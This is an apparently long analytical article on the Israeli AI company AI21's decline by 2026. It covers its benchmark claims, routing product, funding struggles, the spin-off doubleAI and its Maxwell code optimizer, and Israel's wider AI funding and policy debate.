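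According to Plushcap's *June 2026 Summaries* (2026), a digest of AI21's blog, AI21's agent resolved 60.9% of the issues. AI21 reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, resolved 56.2% at the same cost. AI21's agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which scored 53.8% in an ordinary loop of reasoning and acting.

The gain of about seven points came from changing the order of work. A coding agent normally explores the code and then writes a fix. AI21 had the agent draft several solutions first and used them to decide which parts of the code to examine more closely. A failed draft often shows what the agent has overlooked, so the second round of exploration can be much narrower.

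This is good engineering, but it also shows how far AI21 had moved from 2021, when it was competing with OpenAI's model, to 2026, when it was getting a better score out of one. Nebius developed the benchmark, as its *Behind SWE-rebench* explains, and had become AI21's partner less than three weeks before the post appeared. Automatic tests leave little room for favoritism in the scoring, but AI21 chose which benchmark to publicize.

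Another post that month reported a score of 64.38 on DeepResearch Bench II, which checks research reports against 9,430 criteria written by experts. AI21 got this score by merging existing reports in pairs until one was left, rather than by building a new agent. The reports came from the agents ranked 7th to 13th, none of which had scored above 45. Merging raises the score because the benchmark gives a lot of weight to how many relevant facts a report contains, and seven reports together contain more than any one of them. A customer would have to pay for seven agents to use this method.

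### A crowded market for routing

AI21's third post in June introduced a router, software that sends each request to the cheapest model able to handle it. There was demand for such software. In August the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, a routing service with 8 million users, for more than $8 billion, according to Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026). Meta was reportedly working on a router too.

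On August 11 Nvidia also released NeMo Switchyard, a free routing library. Nvidia said that in its internal tests the software came close to the accuracy of the best models at nearly a third of the cost of using Claude Opus 4.8 for everything. The announcement names ten partners, but not AI21. AI21's Maestro also chooses tools and strategies, but routing, the part that is easiest to explain to customers, is now available for free.

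Nvidia has nevertheless embraced a new AI21 product, according to גלעד (2026) in *עברנו חמישה שלבי אבל בשעה*. Shoham and Goshen gave an interview to Globes on November 5, 2026, and the article's headline quotes the founders as saying they went through the five stages of grief in an hour.

### Why AI21 fell behind

Lack of capital is probably enough to explain the gap between AI21 and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it explains less about the gap with Cohere and Mistral. At the end of 2023 Cohere had announced about $435 million in funding, roughly $100 million more than AI21, and the large difference between them came later. Investors were putting money into almost every company with a language model in 2024 and 2025. Several of the richest already owned shares in AI21 and knew the company well, but they did not finance another large round. The shortage of money looks partly like a result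 of AI21's earlier weakness, which it then made worse because the company could not pay for the training that might have produced a stronger model.

AI21 attributed some of its trouble raising money to the war. In June 2025, a month after the first report of the $300 million round, a missile hit the building next to its office during the first war with Iran. A second war with Iran had left the office almost empty when Shoham gave the interview in Calcalist's *Both the utopia and apocalypse scenarios ignore AI's limitations*. The disruption was severe and could well have delayed a deal. But Israeli AI companies were still attracting investors and buyers. AI21 completed its 2023 round six weeks after the October 7 attack, Shashua's newer company, AAI, reportedly reached a valuation of $1 billion in 2025, and Nebius bought Tavily in 2026.

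The small home market is an even weaker argument, because Cohere grew in Canada, which is not a large market either. Unlike AI21, Mistral may have benefited from European customers who wanted a European supplier, but AI21 always sold mainly to companies abroad.

Calcalist's criticism that AI21 did too many things at once is more convincing. The company had about 260 people at its peak and was developing a consumer app, a family of large models and a system for agents, all against much larger competitors. Shoham has said that Wordtune was never meant to be the core business, so it is harder to see why AI21 kept developing it until 2025. Globes counts four changes of business focus. The founders discussed their mistakes in the November interview.

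Goshen says in Pitango's *Founder Story* that most founders begin by identifying a problem and that AI21's founders took an unusual approach. Critics quoted by Calcalist say Shashua habitually tries to educate the market instead of adapting to it. But AI21 was right that businesses would pay for models built for them, as Cohere's and Mistral's revenue shows, and it was probably right that they wanted reliability. It was wrong to expect an efficient design to provide that reliability. Jamba did badly even on long documents, and a company that needed dependable answers had little reason to choose it over a more capable model.

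## AI21 in Israel's AI industry and job market

Israelis expected more of AI21 than of most startups. Globes wrote in its introduction to a November 2026 interview with Shoham and Goshen that people had once seen the company as Israel's great promise in AI. Jurassic-1's size and Shashua's reputation both raised expectations. After Mobileye's success, investors and employees assumed that he was several steps ahead in his later ventures too, according to Globes' *Amnon Shashua doubles down on doubleAI* (2026).

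In an opinion piece for Calcalist, Micha Breakstone described companies like AI21 as "a good start, but not enough" and called for a national effort that might include an Israeli version of OpenAI. He complained that nobody had carried out the plan to make Israel an AI power that a committee under Isaac Ben-Israel and Eviatar Matania published in 2019.

AI21's most distinctive contribution to Israel was probably its work on language. Jamba 1.5, released in August 2024, was its first family of models with full support for Hebrew and Arabic. Goshen told CTech that other models could handle Hebrew but did not treat it as a core language. He said AI21 included it "for Zionist reasons", since Hebrew was not a significant market for the company. Hebrew support therefore depended on the goodwill of a business that made its money in other markets, and AI21 stopped developing Jamba less than two years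 later. Even while AI21 was still developing it, Jamba does not seem to have met Israel's need for a Hebrew model. An opinion piece in The Jerusalem Post lists a sovereign Hebrew language model among the things Israel still needs.

AI21 also gave Israel published research, including Jamba's weights and the experiments behind its design. This did little to change the country's standing, judging by what Yair Snir, a partner in Michael Dell's venture fund, said at a conference in October 2026. He was frustrated when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its model in late 2024, because he would have expected a faster, cheaper and more efficient model to come from Israel (Globes' *Shashua* (2026)). AI21 had tried to build that kind of model months earlier with Jamba, which was efficient but lacked the quality that made DeepSeek famous.

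### Where AI21's people came from and went

Some of AI21's early ideas and people came from Shashua's research group at the Hebrew University. Yoav Levine and Noam Wies led the work on network depth that guided Jurassic-1's architecture, and Or Sharir co-wrote the Jurassic-1 paper. Constantin (2026) notes in *doubleAI's Maxwell rewrites code as it runs to cut compute costs* that all three later co-founded doubleAI, another Tel Aviv company, with Shashua. Levine came to doubleAI from AI21, and Wies came from OrCam, a Shashua company that makes devices for people with impaired vision.

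Shashua helped set up doubleAI in late 2023, around the time AI21 completed its largest funding round, and was involved in both companies for more than two years. In July 2026 he told AI21 he intended to leave the company and its board, according to Calcalist's *Amnon Shashua to leave AI21 after nine years*. By August he had announced his retirement as AI21's chairman and was looking for someone to succeed him as chief executive of Mobileye. People familiar with his plans told Globes that doubleAI was progressing more slowly than he had hoped and that he needed to return to intensive research.

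Two of Shashua's other companies were also in difficulty. OrCam had lost an estimated 90% of its value, and his digital bank, One Zero, had accumulated losses of 1.2 billion shekels. In the November interview, Shoham and Goshen described their separation from Shashua as healthy.

The 110 people AI21 laid off in May are harder to trace. The main destination the press has reported for AI21's engineers is Nebius, but both companies dispute that report, and it concerned the team that remained after the layoffs.

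The loss of 110 jobs was small for Israel's technology workforce as a whole. Wix, an Israeli maker of website-building tools, announced about 1,000 layoffs around the same time (Globes' *Wix wonderkid launches large language model* (2026)). The loss may have mattered more among people who know how to train models. According to the Jerusalem Post's article, fewer than 120 Israelis work in core AI research. That must be a narrow definition, since AI21 alone had about 260 employees in all roles at its peak. But if the number of specialists is anywhere near that low, a few dozen changing employers is significant.

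### doubleAI

The Israeli press also calls doubleAI by its earlier names, AAI and AA-I. Its other founders are Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Mobileye's chief technology officer, and Gal Beniamini, who came from the Weizmann Institute of Science. By December 2026 the company had raised more than $220 million, most recently at a valuation of $1 billion, according to Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* (2026). In October the newspaper had given the total as $200 million, which may be a rounded figure. The investors include Nvidia and the Israeli fund Pitango, which had both backed AI21, and the American funds Lightspeed and Bessemer.

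The company pairs agents that search for ideas with a verifier, built on conventional algorithms, that accepts only results it can prove mathematically. In October 2026, doubleAI used this approach to solve the longest path problem, which had been open for 38 years. The problem concerns the longest route between two points in a network that visits no point more than once. Shashua said the work cost no more than $2,000, mostly for the tokens the agents used. That presumably excludes salaries and the cost of developing the system.

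It was an impressive result for a small company, but by then the frontier developers were producing similar results almost routinely. Shashua himself was more struck by Claude's proof of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about the limits of computation. He told Globes that no human mathematician would have thought to use the tools Claude chose.

The company's first commercial product, Maxwell, came out on October 19. Coding agents write source code for people to read and edit, whereas Maxwell monitors a running program and rewrites its machine code to suit the hardware and data, without changing the source code. No human reviews these changes, so the verifier must prove that each one preserves the program's behavior. Some of the faster versions are valid only under certain conditions, and a guard returns control to the original code if those conditions stop holding.

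According to doubleAI, Maxwell made data pipelines more than 38 times faster and the low-level programs that run AI models more than 4.5 times faster. It also cut one early customer's computing costs by 67%. LTX, which builds open-weight models for several kinds of media, found that Maxwell made its model run twice as fast. The LTX figure is probably the best guide to what a customer can expect, because companies tend to announce their most favorable cases. Doubling the speed would still halve the GPU time LTX needs for the same work. doubleAI plans to charge a share of the savings, Constantin reports, so its income will depend on how much customers save.

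Like AI21 with Jamba, doubleAI is selling efficiency, but it has an easier case to make. Jamba customers had to give up a more capable model to get the savings, whereas Maxwell customers keep their existing software and can measure the difference on their bills.

### Who trains models in Israel in late 2026

The table covers AI21 and the other organizations closest to its former business.

| Organization | Work on models | Ownership |
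|---|---|---|
| AI21 | Trained large language models until May 2026; now sells Maestro | Israeli company with foreign shareholders, including Google and Nvidia |
| doubleAI | Develops its own models for code, mathematics and science | Israeli company with American and Israeli investors |
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | Developing a large language model to rival GPT and Claude | American company with an office in Tel Aviv |
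| Base44 | Trains a language model for building apps | Part of Wix, an Israeli company listed on Nasdaq |
| Nvidia | Develops hardware and software in Israel | American |
| Nebius | Rents out computing power and runs Israel's national supercomputer | Dutch company listed on Nasdaq |

SSI is the only one of these whose Israeli staff are clearly working to match the leading general models. Ilya Sutskever, an Israeli and OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it after leaving that company. It has raised $7 billion, about 20 times AI21's total, and has just over 50 employees in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Nvidia invested about $5 billion of that money. In late August, one of SSI's investors said that its first language model was days away. Experts speculated that the model could update its own weights while reading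 a document, which would reduce the advantage of scale.

Base44 has a much narrower aim. It lets people create apps by describing them, and until June 2026 it relied on models from Google and other developers. Its founder, Maor Shlomo, says that general models can both write code and quote Chinese poetry, and that a model trained for Base44's users should serve them better and at a lower price. The company says its model already performs competitively with the ones it replaces. Shlomo also told Globes that few groups in Israel train models.

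Snir has said that, of the many AI companies his fund had invested in, doubleAI was the first developing its own models (Globes' *Amnon Shashua's doubleAI unveils code execution model* (2026)). But doubleAI's stated results concern speed and correctness, and Maxwell is not a general model for sale to businesses. AI21 left no obvious successor in Israel's market for such models.

Ownership is a limited guide to which AI companies count as Israeli. Nvidia has invested in both AI21 and doubleAI. Nebius is legally Dutch, but it has a large development center in Tel Aviv and runs Israel's national supercomputer, the state's main AI machine, from a data center in Modi'in. Its founders, Arkady Volozh and Roman Chernin, live in Israel, as do several other senior executives, according to Globes.

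Control matters more when a company decides what to cut. Nvidia also has hardware and physical sites in Israel, and one expert told Calcalist that such centers would strengthen the industry around them. Intel, however, decided in September 2026 to close its Israeli research labs for agents and for running models efficiently (Globes' *Intel shuts down Israel AI lab* (2026)). AI21 specialized in both areas.

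### Whether Israel or AI21 was the problem

Some Israelis see AI21's decline as evidence that the country cannot supply the money and computing power that leading models need. Shashua made the general argument at the October conference, saying that computer science used to need only brains but AI needs massive investment in computing. He said many Israeli founders therefore set up their companies in the United States, "where the big money is", while the state is still deliberating. Lilian (2026), in *AI*, a commentary for the Israeli trade site People and Computers, says more bluntly that the competition is between Washington and Beijing and that Israel is not a contender.

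Shashua overstated the state's inaction. He listed an Israeli supercomputer among the things still under discussion, although Nebius was already running one in April. He may have had a much larger machine in mind. He also has a stake in the outcome, because subsidized computing would help doubleAI.

The Israel Innovation Authority, the state agency for technology policy, accepts that Israel cannot match the great powers. In its May 2025 national program, it described an investment race in which leading countries were trying to secure their own computing infrastructure (Israel Innovation Authority, 2025). Its April 2026 strategy advises Israel against "chasing leadership in a technological race it cannot win" (Israel Innovation Authority, 2026). The authority wants the vast majority of Israeli technology companies to build on AI instead. An opinion piece in Ynetnews similarly argues that Israel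 should compete in algorithms, security and business software, and that a debate about large models alone misses most of the industry. On this view, AI21 chose the wrong field to compete in, and its failure has few implications for other Israeli companies.

Israel does not lack money for AI in general. AI funding there rose from almost $5 billion in 2024 to $7.9 billion in 2025, according to JNS's *Israel needs to remain in the forefront of the AI race*. All the money AI21 ever raised is about 4% of that one year's total. Typical investments are small, though. In the first half of 2025, Israeli startups of all kinds raised about $9.3 billion in 367 private rounds (JNS's *Israel playing catch up in AI after two years of war*), or

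$9.3 billion ÷ 367 ≈ $25 million per round.

That is enough to build an application or a security product. Anthropic's February 2026 round alone was almost four times all AI funding in Israel in 2025. Local investors could not plausibly have closed that gap by changing their habits.

The state could not have closed the funding gap either. An internal government committee suggested spending 25 billion shekels ($7.7 billion) on AI over five years, or about $1.5 billion a year. SSI alone has raised nearly the whole amount, and the state's money would have to cover much more than training models. An opinion piece in Calcalist that supports national data centers concedes that Israel can never match other governments' budgets for them.

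Funding on this scale could, however, support a company of Cohere's size, since Cohere has raised a little over $2 billion. France and Canada, the home countries of Mistral and Cohere, are both on Calcalist's list of Israel's rivals for third place in AI behind the United States and China. A lack of capital is therefore a better explanation for why Israel and AI21 are behind OpenAI than for why they are behind Mistral. Shashua's fundraising supports this conclusion. Working from Tel Aviv, he and his colleagues raised more than $200 million for doubleAI, partly from AI21's backers, during the years when AI21 could not close another round. Those investors were willing to fund Israeli model developers but evidently preferred doubleAI's plan.

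Base44 is good evidence for the Innovation Authority's preference for applications. In May 2026, the month AI21 gave up selling models, Base44's annual recurring revenue reached about $150 million, at least three times AI21's yearly sales. Base44, which uses other companies' models, had grown that revenue from a few million dollars in about a year. Applications are still risky, though. Wix, which owns Base44, had lost 72% of its market value in a year, partly because investors expected AI to hurt its older business.

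A company that builds on foreign models also needs continued access to them. Shortly before Base44 launched its own model, the US government blocked foreign nationals from using a model from Anthropic. Shlomo had started the project months earlier to save money and gain independence, and he said the block made it more important. The risk of losing access is a stronger argument than national prestige for keeping some model developers in Israel. Their models would need to be good enough to keep Israeli products working if a supplier cut them off, but would not have to match the best American ones. Open-weight models from abroad offer some of the same protection, because a company can keep running a model it has already downloaded.
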